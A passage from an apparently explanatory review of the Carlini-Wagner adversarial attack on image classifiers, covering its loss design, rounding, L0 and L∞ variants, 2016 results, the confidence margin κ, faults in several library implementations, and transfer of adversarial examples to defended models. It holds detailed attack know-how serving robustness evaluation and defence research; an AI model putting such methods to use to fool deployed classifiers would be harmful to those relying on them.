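| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the loss | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |

Clipping inside the loss gave figures 12% to 24% higher than the change of variables. Projection did about as well as the change of variables for the easiest target and 2% better for the other two, so this comparison gives no reason to choose the change of variables over projection. In the untargeted test in the earlier version of the paper, the change of variables did best, at 1.11, compared with 1.16 for clipping inside the loss and 1.27 for projection. The choice between projection and the change of variables seems to matter much less than the choice of $f$.

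The change of variables has a measured weakness outside the three standard distances. *EAD* (2017) adds the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, weighted by $\beta$, to the squared distance. This favours perturbations that leave many pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ lowered the sum when the attack used an optimiser designed for such terms. With the change of variables, raising $\beta$ made almost no difference to the sum, although the success rate was similar.

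### Rounding to whole pixel values

Adam works with continuous numbers, but image files store pixel values as integers. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the search and round the result afterwards. They note that earlier work could mostly disregard rounding because the perturbations were large. Rounding barely alters a change of 0.1, which is about 25 steps of 1/255.

The new attack's perturbations can be much smaller than one step. On ImageNet, the mean $L_2$ distance was 0.32 for the easiest target. Spread evenly over all 268,203 values, that would be less than a sixth of a step per value, and plain rounding would restore the original image exactly. A saved image at this distance must concentrate the change in fewer values, for example by changing about 6,700 of them by one step each. Rounding is hardly a problem on MNIST, because a distance of 1.36 spread over 784 pixels is about 12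 steps per pixel.

When rounding the pixel values stops an adversarial example from getting the target label, Carlini and Wagner run a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time until the image gets that label again. They report that this search never failed, and they count an attack as a success only if the rounded image gets the target label.

An attack can succeed after rounding and still leave the image farther from the original than necessary. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with their own minimum-distance attack, running it for 100 steps. The mean $L_2$ distance was 1.43 when they rounded only at the end, but 0.32 when they rounded after every step, which let later steps compensate. Both versions succeeded on every image. The experiment did not use the Carlini-Wagner attack or its greedy repair, but it shows how much late rounding can increase the distance when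 perturbations are this small.

Later methods choose the direction of rounding more carefully. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as a separate optimisation problem. Each of $n$ values can be rounded down or up, which gives $2^n$ possible images, and rounding to the nearest whole number produces only one of them. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient of the loss to decide whether to round each value up or down.

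### The L0 attack

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of changed pixels directly, because moving a changed pixel closer to its original value doesn't lower the count until the pixel gets all the way back. Carlini and Wagner instead run the $L_2$ attack repeatedly, allowing every pixel to change in the first run. After each successful run, they find the pixel that contributed least to the result and freeze it at its original value. When the attack fails, they return the result of the last successful run.

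The $L_0$ attack scores each pixel by multiplying its change by the gradient at the adversarial example. The product estimates how much that pixel's change contributed to reaching the target. In the linear example, each unit of change adds 3 to the logit gap at the first pixel and 4 at the second, and the $L_2$ attack returns the perturbation $(1.2, 1.6)$. The first pixel contributed $3\times1.2=3.6$ to the gap and the second $4\times1.6=6.4$, so the attack freezes the first pixel and runs again, which gives $(0, 2.5)$. Freezing the second pixel as well would leave nothing to change, so the search ends with an $L_0$ distance of 1 and an $L_2$ distance of 2.5, up from 2.

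The paper's formula for this rule has a sign problem. It freezes the pixel with the smallest $g_i\cdot\delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of $f$. Since $f$ falls as the target class's score gains on the highest other score, the products in the example are −3.6 and −6.4, and the formula would freeze the pixel with −6.4, which is the more useful one. The explanation beside the formula makes clear that Carlini and Wagner intend to freeze the less useful pixel.

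The program *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) multiplies absolute values instead, which removes the problem with the sign. But it takes the gradient of the whole loss at a point where the attack has already succeeded. The penalty is normally zero there, so the gradient comes from the distance term and the score depends mostly on how far the pixel moved. Carlini and Wagner report that a simpler rule, freezing the pixel that moved least, changes 1.5 times as many pixels as their own rule, so it is unclear whether this program would reproduce the $L_0$ distances in their paper.

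Freezing one pixel at a time would be slow, so Carlini's program freezes several per round when their scores are low. The limit per round is roughly 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels, or 6 pixels when 400 have changed and 3 when 100 have changed. Each round starts from the previous round's solution, not from the original image. This "warm start" saves many steps because the two solutions are usually similar. If a round fails, the attack doubles $c$ and tries again, giving up only when $c$ passes a limit (2 million in the program, $10^{10}$ in the paper).

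The L0 attack never unfreezes a pixel, so it can change more pixels than necessary if it freezes one too early from the smallest possible set of changed pixels. JSMA is also greedy, but it adds pixels to the set instead of removing them.

### The L∞ attack

The obvious approach to $L_\infty$ is to put the largest change into the loss:

$$c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\|\delta\|_\infty$$

Carlini and Wagner tried using the $L_\infty$ distance itself as the distance term in gradient descent, and got very poor results because it acts on only one pixel value at a time. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The $L_\infty$ distance is 0.50, and its gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. A descent step reduces the first change, but the distance term doesn't penalize growth in the second if that helps to reach the target. The next image may have changes of 0.49 and 0.50. The gradient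 then acts only on the second pixel, and the search can go back and forth like this without making progress.

The remedy is to penalise every large change at once. The attack sets a threshold $\tau$ and minimises

$$c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\sum_i \max(|\delta_i|-\tau,\;0)$$

With $\tau=0.45$, both pixels in the example are over the threshold, both have a gradient of 1, and both changes shrink together. A change below the threshold costs nothing. (The formula in the paper omits the absolute value. Taken literally, it would let the attack darken pixels by any amount for free.)

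The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. No valid change can exceed 1, so in the first round the distance term is zero and the attack only has to reach the target class. If every change in the solution is below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer keep all changes below $\tau$. The mean result on CIFAR-10 for a random target is 0.013, and it takes 42 reductions to bring $\tau$ below that value. As in the $L_0$ attack, $c$ starts low and doubles after each failure up to a fixed limit.

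*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) uses the name "Carlini & Wagner $L_\infty$ attack" for a different method, in which the user fixes the norm bound $\varepsilon$ in advance. A change of variables keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value while the optimiser looks for a misclassification. According to the toolbox's documentation, the original method takes more computation and does not guarantee a distance below $\varepsilon$. A result from the toolbox's version therefore shows whether the search succeeded within one bound, whereas the 2016 attack tries to find the smallest bound that works.

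### Results on undefended networks in 2016

Carlini and Wagner tested all three attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 labelled correctly. The MNIST network was 99.5% accurate. For comparison, they implemented DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version themselves, and used a library version of JSMA that they had made 50 times faster. They ran JSMA once with logits and once with probabilities. For both gradient sign methods, they searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked on each image. An attack counted as successful if it reached the target label, however much it changed the image.

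Each cell of the table gives mean distances for the easiest, a random and the hardest target class, in that order. The success rate was 100% unless a percentage follows the number, and the means cover only successful attacks. DeepFool is untargeted, so its single figure is comparable with the figure for the easiest target.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
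| $L_2$ | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 / 1.76 / 2.60 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.96 / 2.22 |
| $L_2$ | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| $L_0$ | Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 | 48 / 410 / 5,200 |
| $L_0$ | JSMA, logits | 20 / 56 / 180 (98%) | 20 / 58 / 150 | not feasible |
| $L_0$ | JSMA, probabilities | 17 / 45 / 100 | 25 / 110 / 240 | not feasible |
| $L_\infty$ | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.0092 / 0.013 / 0.019 | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.01 |
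| $L_\infty$ | Fast gradient sign | 0.22 / 0.26 (42%) / none (0%) | 0.015 (99%) / 0.029 (51%) / 0.34 (1%) | 0.004 / 0.064 (2%) / none (0%) |
| $L_\infty$ | Iterated gradient sign | 0.14 / 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.0078 / 0.014 / 0.023 | 0.004 / 0.01 (99%) / 0.03 (98%) |

The three new attacks succeeded on every image and every target tested. Carlini and Wagner report that their $L_0$ and $L_2$ distances were 2 to 10 times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. That is roughly right, although on MNIST DeepFool's mean $L_2$ distance was only 1.6 times that of the new $L_2$ attack.

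The $L_0$ comparison on ImageNet is weak evidence of how well JSMA searches, because Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA there and recorded it as failing on every image. JSMA scores pairs of pixel values, and an Inception v3 image has so many that one step would take about $2^{36}$ operations. Their own attack had to change more pixels on ImageNet than on MNIST, but a much smaller share of the image. For a random target, it changed 410 of 89,401 pixels (about 0.5%) on ImageNet and 16 of 784 (2%) on MNIST.

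The new attack's advantage was smaller under $L_\infty$. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the iterated gradient sign method found closer examples, with a mean distance of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092 for the new attack. The new attack found closer examples for random and hardest targets on all three datasets. The difference was clearest on ImageNet, where its mean distance for the hardest targets was a third of the other method's.

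All three $L_\infty$ attacks tie at 0.004 for the easiest target on ImageNet. This is one step in pixel value, the smallest change an image file can record, so no attack that saves a valid image could do better. Carlini and Wagner say they could reach any desired label on ImageNet by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, but their averages support this only for the easiest target. The mean was 0.006 for a random target, about one and a half steps, and 0.01 for the hardest target, about two and a half.

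The $L_2$ figures for MNIST (1.36, 1.76 and 2.60) are also odd, because they are much lower than the 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 that the same loss gave when Carlini and Wagner compared candidate functions. Squaring the lower figures gives 1.85, 3.10 and 6.76, which is close to the higher ones. Carlini and Wagner therefore probably used squared distances in the comparison, as the loss does. If so, the ranking of the methods stays the same, but the differences are smaller than they look. For example, the disadvantage of clipping inside the loss falls from 12–24% to 6–12%.

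Some changes were visible despite their small distances. On MNIST, the $L_0$ perturbations were noticeable, and turning a 7 into a 6 left visible marks even under $L_2$. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could not tell any of the $L_\infty$ examples they displayed from the originals.

Carlini and Wagner also ran the attacks on a completely black image, with each digit as the target. Papernot et al. had done this with JSMA under $L_0$, and a person could recognise the target in their images for 0, 2, 3 and 5. With the new attacks, none of the targets was recognisable. The black image needed no change for the target 1, because the network already classified it as a 1.

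### What the attack costs

Carlini and Wagner estimated that their $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than the iterated gradient sign method. Their $L_0$ attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their improved version of JSMA. No attack took more than a few minutes per image. They did not publish exact times because the implementations differed too much. For instance, their $L_2$ program ran 10 to 100 times faster because it attacked hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, which their $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ programs did not do. Warm starts kept the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ attacks about as fast as a single-start $L_2$ attack on the small datasets, but the $L_0$ attack was much slower on ImageNet.

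The Carlini-Wagner attack takes longer than other attacks because it runs more steps, though each step takes about as long. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.53 seconds per ImageNet image for 100 steps of the attack, compared with 1.08 for the iterated gradient sign method and 1.36 for an $L_2$ version of PGD. Most of that time goes into computing the gradient, which all these methods do. But trying nine values of the weight $c$ with 10,000 steps each takes 90,000 steps. *Decoupling Direction and Norm* also attributes the attack's slowness to the search over $c$ and the thousands of steps it often needs.

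Carlini and Wagner ran Adam for 10,000 steps for completeness, although they found that it reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases. Carlini's program has an option to end a run early when the loss stops falling.

Fixing $c$ saves more time but is riskier. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) suggest it to speed up the attack in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, and *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes another software library, leaves $c$ for the user to set. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in an untargeted test, using either 20 steps at each of five values of $c$ or 100 steps at one value for each image. Using a single value lowered the success rate from 99% to 87% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 97% on ImageNet, where it also raised the mean distance of the successes from 1.70 to 2.57. They had tuned the single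 value for each dataset, and concluded that no one value would suit all the ImageNet images.

Both versions had about a thousandth of the steps that Carlini's defaults allow, so their distances are a poor guide to the distances the attack can reach. Someone could easily run a much weaker search like these under the same name. A robustness figure from the Carlini-Wagner attack is therefore hard to interpret without the number of weights tried, the number of steps and the learning rate.

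## The confidence margin and which examples it returns

Every distance in the comparison above comes from an attack with the confidence margin κ at 0, where any win for the target class counts, however narrow. The loss in the finished attack can demand a clearer win:

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

The inner difference is the same as in $f_6$, but the outer maximum now limits it to at least −κ instead of 0. With κ = 5, an image on which the target trails by 2 has $f=2$, a tie gives 0, a lead of 3 gives −3, and leads of 5 and 9 both give −5. Descent can therefore lower the loss by widening the target's lead until it reaches 5. Beyond that, the gradient of $f$ is zero, so descent can only reduce the distance.

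Carlini and Wagner describe control over the margin as a side benefit of this loss and raise κ above 0 only in their experiments on transfer.

Carlini's program uses a shifted version, $\max(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t+\kappa,\;0)$, which is $f+\kappa$. For any penalty weight $c$, the shift adds the constant $c\kappa$ to the total loss, so it doesn't change the gradient or the best image. The shifted version is zero exactly when the target leads by at least κ. The earlier theory of exact penalties therefore applies, with this condition replacing "the image has the target label". On a ReLU network, some finite $c$ is again large enough, provided at least one valid image reaches the margin.

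### Why the nearest example sits exactly at the margin

If the target class trails on the original image, the nearest image where it leads by at least 5 has a lead of exactly 5. Suppose the nearest such image had a lead of 8 instead. The lead changes continuously along the straight line from the original to that image, so it equals 5 at some point before the end. The image at that point is valid and closer to the original, so the image with a lead of 8 can't be the nearest. The same argument rules out any other lead above 5.

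With κ = 0, the argument gives a gap of exactly 0. The nearest adversarial example lies on the decision boundary, where $t$ ties with another class, and the attack returns an image just beyond it. Even a small disturbance in the wrong direction, such as rounding the pixels, can undo the misclassification. With a larger κ, the attack returns an image further inside the region that the network labels $t$, so the misclassification can survive some disturbance.

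The minimum distance can't fall as κ rises, because every image with a lead of at least 5 also has a lead of at least 0. The distances an attack reports can fall, though, if its search does better at the larger margin. If the network already gives the original image the target label with a lead of 2, the image needs no change at κ = 0, but at κ = 5 the attack has to increase the lead by 3.

When the decision boundary is curved, a larger margin can also change the direction of the best perturbation. Suppose that in one direction the target class's logit ties the highest other logit at distance 2 but never leads it by more than 3. In another direction, the tie comes at distance 2.5, and the lead then keeps growing and reaches 5 at distance 3.5. The best example for κ = 0 lies in the first direction and the best example for κ = 5 lies in the second, so scaling up the first perturbation would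 never produce the second.

### The linear example with a margin

In the earlier example with two pixels, the target starts 10 behind and gains at most 5 per unit of $L_2$ distance. A lead of κ therefore takes a distance of

$$\frac{10+\kappa}{5}$$

Until the image reaches the margin, the squared-distance loss is lowest at a distance of $2.5c$, as before. The smallest successful weight makes $2.5c$ equal to the required distance, so $c=2(10+\kappa)/25$.

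| κ | Distance required | Perturbation | Smallest successful $c$ | Lead reached if $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 6 | (3.6, 4.8) | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Here the direction of the perturbation stays the same as κ increases, and each extra unit of margin adds 0.2 units of distance. The image for κ = 5 is 1 unit beyond the boundary, so a disturbance shorter than 1 unit cannot change its label.

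The distance needed to reach a margin depends on how the attacker measures it. Under $L_\infty$, both pixels can move by the full amount, so each unit of distance adds 7 to the gap, and the three margins require distances of about 1.4, 2.1 and 4.3.

Under $L_0$ the distance rises in whole steps. If neither pixel can change by more than 3, the second pixel alone can add 12 to the gap, which covers the starting deficit of 10 but not the 15 needed for κ = 5. Raising κ from 0 to 5 therefore raises the $L_0$ distance from 1 to 2. Changing both pixels to their limits adds 21 to the gap, so no image reaches κ = 20. Pixels in real images are also limited, to values between 0 and 1, so on any network no image can reach a large enough κ.

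### From logits to probabilities

A lead in logits translates into a minimum probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{Z(x')_t}$ gives

$$F(x')_t=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ne t}e^{Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t}}$$

If the target leads by at least κ, each term in the sum is at most $e^{-\kappa}$. With $m$ classes there are $m-1$ such terms, so

$$F(x')_t\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+(m-1)e^{-\kappa}}$$

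For a given lead, the probability is lowest when all the other classes tie for second place. If the lead is exactly κ, the probability also cannot exceed $1/(1+e^{-\kappa})$, which it approaches when one other class has nearly all the remaining probability. For κ = 5 and ten classes, the two limits are 0.943 and 0.993.

| κ | Target's probability divided by the runner-up's, at least | Minimum probability, 10 classes | Minimum probability, 1,000 classes |
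|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.943 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.9996 | 0.957 |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.99999998 | 0.999998 |

The number of classes matters a lot at moderate margins. A lead of 5 guarantees 94% on MNIST or CIFAR-10 but only 13% on ImageNet, where the same 94% would take a lead of about 9.7. To guarantee a probability $p$, the attacker needs

$$\kappa=\ln\frac{(m-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

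For 99% this comes to 6.8 with ten classes and 11.5 with a thousand.

Many programs call κ "confidence", which in machine learning usually means the highest softmax probability. Someone who enters 0.9 to get examples with 90% confidence actually sets κ to require a lead of 0.9 logits. On a ten-class network, that lead guarantees a probability of only 21%, and guaranteeing 90% requires κ = 4.4.

By κ = 20, the minimum probability for ten classes already rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit numbers. Examples with leads of 20 and 40 therefore look equally certain, although the second may be much further from the boundary.

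### Why κ has no common scale

Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by 10 multiplies every logit by 10. The largest logit stays the largest, so no image changes its label. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes more generally that multiplying all logits by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the adversarial examples unchanged. Adding a number also leaves the gap between logits unchanged, so the same examples meet a given κ. But multiplying by 10 makes the gap 10 times as large, so an example needs only a tenth of the original gap to meet the same κ.

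In the linear example, multiplying the logits by 10 makes the gap start at −100 and rise by up to 50 per unit of distance. The boundary is still at distance 2, but a lead of 5 now requires a distance of 105/50 = 2.1, compared with 3 in the original network. Dividing the logits by 10 instead makes the gap start at −1 and rise by up to 0.5 per unit, so the same lead requires a distance of 12.

| Logits multiplied by | Distance at κ = 0 | Distance at κ = 5 | Smallest successful $c$ at κ = 5 |
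|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 12 | 48 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.084 |

These three networks agree on the label of every image, so they are equally robust, but a comparison at κ = 5 would rank them very differently. Such a comparison can even rank a less robust network above a more robust one. For example, a fourth network could have its boundary at distance 2.5 and logits on the larger scale, with a gap that starts at −125 and rises by 50 per unit of distance. At κ = 5 its distance is 130/50 = 2.6, so it looks less robust than the original network, whose distance is 3, although its boundary is further away.

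Logit scales differ this much between real networks. Defensive distillation alone produced logits about a hundred times the usual size, and on that scale a lead of 5 is close to a tie. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose logits were so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy vanished for almost every input value. PGD was ineffective until the evaluators divided the logits by a constant, which changed no label. The paper also notes that the logit difference in the Carlini-Wagner loss depends on scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle interfere with that loss too.

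For comparing the robustness of different networks, κ = 0 is therefore the safe choice. The minimum distance is then independent of scale, and only the penalty weight needs adjusting, which the search over $c$ takes care of. (A fixed $c$ would bring the problem back. In the linear example, the smallest successful weight at κ = 0 is 8, 0.8 or 0.08, depending on the scale.)

If the comparison needs a positive margin, one option is to set κ in proportion to each network's logits, for instance to half the average lead of the correct class on unmodified images. In the linear example, this gives κ = 5 for the original network and κ = 50 for the multiplied one, and both distances are 3. This convention is only a partial solution, because a network's logits can grow faster in some regions than in others.

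Matching the probabilities doesn't help, since equal κ already guarantees the same minimum odds for the target class over every other class. But a network can output higher odds without any change in its labels.

### The penalty weight and the fixed budget

The penalty weight $c$ and the margin κ both push the image towards the target, and software documentation tends to blur them. The comments in Carlini's program, for instance, say that $c$ tunes the relative importance of "distance and confidence". But κ sets where the push ends, and $c$ sets how hard it is. In the linear example, the image comes to rest at whichever of two distances is smaller:

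$$\min\Big(2.5c,\;\frac{10+\kappa}{5}\Big)$$

Raising κ from 5 to 20 at $c=1$ does not change the result, because the image stops at distance 2.5 with a lead of 2.5 in both cases. A larger margin has an effect only if $c$ is large enough for the search to reach it, so a user who fixes $c$ may set a margin that the search cannot reach.

A fixed-budget attack also produces confident mistakes, but it doesn't stop at a set lead. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack programs, describes a trade-off between confidence and distance. Fixed-budget attacks minimise the misclassification loss, which favours confident errors with large perturbations, while minimum-distance attacks give up confidence to keep the perturbation small. A positive κ puts the Carlini-Wagner attack between the two, because the attack then looks for the smallest perturbation that gives the wrong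 class a set lead.

An image with a lead of at least κ exists within distance ε if and only if the minimum distance for that κ is at most ε. In the linear example, the best fixed-budget attack with ε = 6 and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 20 return the same image, which has a lead of 20 and is at distance 6. With ε = 6 and κ = 5, the fixed-budget attack still goes to distance 6, but the Carlini-Wagner attack stops at 3.

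The phrase "CW loss" can obscure this difference. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness*, it means the largest logit among the other classes minus the correct class's logit, which a fixed-budget attack tries to maximise. This loss has no κ and no distance term, so an evaluation that runs PGD on it uses only the logit difference from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Cross-entropy levels off gradually. As the target's logit rises, the loss falls at a rate equal to one minus the target's probability. With ten classes and a target logit 5 above the next highest, that rate is at most 0.057. The logit loss falls at a rate of 1 until the lead reaches κ, then stops falling.

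### A floor in the loss and a test of success

So far κ has been a floor in the loss. The attack also needs a test for whether an image counts as a success. This test determines whether the search raises or lowers $c$ and which images are candidates for the final answer.

Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest $c$ whose solution has $f\le 0$. This condition is right at κ = 0, but at κ = 5 it tests the label and ignores the margin, because their $f$ is already 0 when the target's logit equals the largest of the others. The shifted loss in Carlini's program avoids the problem because it reaches 0 only at the full margin. The CleverHans library's report, by Papernot and colleagues, has a similar ambiguity. It says that $f\le 0$ if and only if the model misclassifies the image, but a few lines later it defines confidence as the logit margin necessary to succeed, which is a different test when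 the margin is positive.

In the linear example with κ = 5, the attack at $c=1$ produces an image with a lead of 2.5. If the success test includes the margin, the image fails, and the search raises $c$ towards 1.2, where the lead reaches 5. If the test checks only the label, the image passes, and the search lowers $c$ towards 0.8, where the lead is 0.

Even with a large $c$ throughout, the attack would return an image that falls short of the margin if its success test checked only the label. The image passes through leads just above 0 on its way to a lead of 5, and the attack keeps the nearest successful image from the whole run. Under a label-only test, that is the first image past the boundary. Later images have larger leads but are further from the original, so they never replace it.

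The user then gets an example with almost no margin, whatever the value of κ, and it may be farther from the original image than the example a run with κ = 0 would find. With κ = 0 the penalty switches off at the boundary, and the distance term can move the image along the boundary to the closest point. With κ = 5 the penalty stays active past the boundary, so in a single run the image crosses once and keeps going. Adam's early steps change both pixels by about the same amount, so with a large $c$ the image would cross near (1.43, 1.43), at a distance of 2.02, while the nearest boundary point is (1.2, 1.6), at a distance of 2. The extra distance is tiny with two pixels, but it could be larger with thousands.

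### What the library code does

Carlini's program subtracts κ from the target's logit and then tests whether the target still has the largest one. Suppose the logits are 3, 9 and 1 and the target is the second class. With κ = 5, the target's logit drops to 4, which is still the largest, so the image passes. With κ = 7, it drops to 2, which is less than 3, so the image fails. For an untargeted attack, the program adds κ to the correct class's logit and requires another class to still have a larger one. The program uses this test both in the search over $c$ and in choosing the final image.

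The version in AdverTorch, Royal Bank of Canada's *carlini_wagner.py* (2018), applies the same test. When no image passes, which becomes more likely as κ grows, Carlini's program returns a grey image and AdverTorch's returns the original. The original is at distance 0, so if a user averages the distances of all images AdverTorch returns without checking them, failures lower the average and make the attack look better.

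Three other programs put κ in the loss but test only the label:

- Torchattacks keeps the nearest image that the network misclassifies, or that has the target label in a targeted attack. By default it runs only 50 steps.
- The MindArmour library, in Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* (2019), also keeps the nearest misclassified image. By default it stops as soon as it has found one for every image in the batch, so descent rarely gets the chance to build up a margin. With that option off, an image's success flag never resets. Every later run then counts as a success for that image, and its $c$ can only fall.
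- The Perceptron benchmark by Baidu (2019) adds κ to the loss after it has already decided whether the image is adversarial. A comment in the code acknowledges that the flag turns true at the boundary, "but sometimes we want additional confidence". The search over $c$ nevertheless follows the flag.

The success test in Baidu's code ignores κ, so a higher confidence value does not give examples that are further away and more strongly misclassified, although the documentation says it does.

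ARES, another robustness library, implements the targeted test correctly, but its untargeted test subtracts κ from the correct class's logit, where Carlini's program adds it. An image then passes once the correct class leads by less than κ, so a larger κ makes the test easier to pass. In the linear example with κ = 5, ARES would accept an image just past distance 1, which the classifier still labels correctly. With κ = 20, it would accept the original image unchanged. ARES also has an error in how it adjusts $c$. The untargeted search lowers $c$ only if the best image still has the original label, which is never true of a real success. The four default runs therefore use weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, even when an earlier run succeeds.

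The following table applies each program's rules to the linear example with κ = 5, assuming that the steps are small and follow the straight path to the boundary.

| Program | An image passes if | Distance returned | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | the target leads by κ | 3 | 5 |
| Royal Bank of Canada | the target leads by κ | 3 | 5 |
| ARES, targeted | the target leads by κ | 3 | 5 |
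| ARES, untargeted | the correct class leads by less than κ | 1 | −5 |
| Torchattacks | it has the wanted label | 2 | 0 |
| Huawei | it has the wanted label | 2 | 0 |
| Baidu | it has the wanted label | 2 | 0 |

Torchattacks can also miscalculate the gap. To find the largest other logit, it replaces the target's logit with 0 and takes the maximum, so it gets 0 when every other logit is negative. It isolates the target's logit in a similar way and reads any negative value as 0. If the target's logit is 5 and every other logit is −4, the true lead is 9 but the program computes 5. If the target's logit is negative, the loss provides no gradient to raise it. Adding 100 to every logit would fix both faults without changing any label or probability, so the program's κ depends on the absolute level of the logits as well as on their scale.

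κ also stops working as intended if a user gives the attack probabilities instead of the logits the formula expects. The usage example in Huawei's documentation does this, because its network ends in a softmax. One probability can't exceed another by more than 1, so with κ = 5 the loss would never become flat, and a program that tests for the margin would reject every image. Huawei's test checks only the label, so it would accept images that lack the margin without any warning.

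Foolbox documents its confidence setting as the level "required for an example to be marked as adversarial", and lists the starting value of $c$ separately. This wording describes a test that includes the margin, but Baidu's case is a reason to check the code before relying on the description.

Benchmarks are unlikely to catch these faults. At κ = 0, subtracting the margin changes nothing, so the two kinds of test give the same result. AttackBench, which compared 102 implementations and reports five programming errors, scores each one by the smallest adversarial perturbation found during the whole run, even if the attack would have returned a different example. This is sensible for measuring minimum distance, but it discards any margin the attack built up.

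The benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) shows that implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. For APGD, a later fixed-budget attack, one library's version scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and another's scored 26%, on a measure of how close an attack comes to the best known perturbations. The paper attributes the difference to small details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss, and advises users to audit an implementation before relying on it.

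A user can check whether a program applies κ by running the attack at κ = 0 and κ = 20, feeding the returned images back through the network and computing the logit gap of each. If the gaps are close to 0 in both runs, the program has ignored the margin. An experiment that set κ to 40 in such a program would still have tested examples close to the decision boundary.

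## What a larger margin does on other models and against detectors

Adversarial examples made on a substitute network rarely transfer to other networks at κ = 0, because they lie just past the substitute's decision boundary and no two networks have exactly the same boundary.

In the linear example, the logit gap on the attacked model is $-10+3\delta_1+4\delta_2$, and the attack returns $(1.2, 1.6)$. Suppose a second model has slightly different weights, and its gap is $-12+4\delta_1+3\delta_2$. On this model the same image has a gap of −2.4 and keeps its original label. With κ = 5 the attack returns $(1.8, 2.4)$, the second model's gap is +2.4, and the example transfers. Any margin above 2.5 is enough for the example to transfer to this model.

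A larger margin helps here because the two models' gradients point in similar directions. If the second model's gap were $-10+4\delta_1-3\delta_2$, then with each step in the direction the attack chose, the change to the first pixel would raise the gap and the change to the second would lower it by the same amount. The gap would stay at $-10$, and the example would not transfer at any margin.

Real networks seem to be closer to the first case. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that two models' boundaries are usually nearer to each other than to the data. In one comparison, a logistic regression model's boundary was about 4 units from the data, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from that boundary. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the boundaries of several ImageNet models align well, which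 partly explains why untargeted examples transfer. Targeted examples are harder to transfer because the second model must output the same wrong label out of 999. According to *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), the 2016 study found that they almost never transfer.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies three influences on transfer: how vulnerable the second model is, how well the two models align, and how much the source model's loss varies. These are all properties of the models, so κ doesn't affect them; it mainly changes how far the adversarial example is from the original input.

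### The original test on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, then attacked one and tested the adversarial examples on the other. As they raised κ from 0 to 40, the transfer rate rose roughly linearly and levelled off near 100% at a κ of about 20. When the second network was defensively distilled, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

The distilled network's unusually large logits cannot explain why adversarial examples needed twice the margin to transfer to it, because κ measures the lead on the source network, and rescaling the distilled network's logits would not change its labels. Its decision boundary may have been a little further away. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, the mean $L_2$ distance for a random target was 2.2, compared with 1.76 for the ordinary network.

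Carlini and Wagner recommend testing defences by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and showing that they fail to transfer to the defended one. The test needs no gradients from the defended model, so it still works if the defence blocks them.

The result comes from small networks on an easy dataset. Carlini and Wagner did not report how far the adversarial images were from the originals at κ = 20 or 40, so the curve does not show whether they were still close.

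### The adversarially trained MNIST model

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3, then invited others to attack it within the same bound. Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped the bound in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, arguing that the largest change to any pixel is a poor measure of visible distortion.

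They gave each of 1,000 random test images a random target. They then attacked undefended networks, either one or three at once, with the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack and EAD, a variant that also penalizes the sum of absolute changes. They ran both attacks at four margins, trying nine values of $c$ with 1,000 steps each. The table shows the share of targeted examples that transferred to the defended model, with the mean $L_2$ distance of the successes in brackets.

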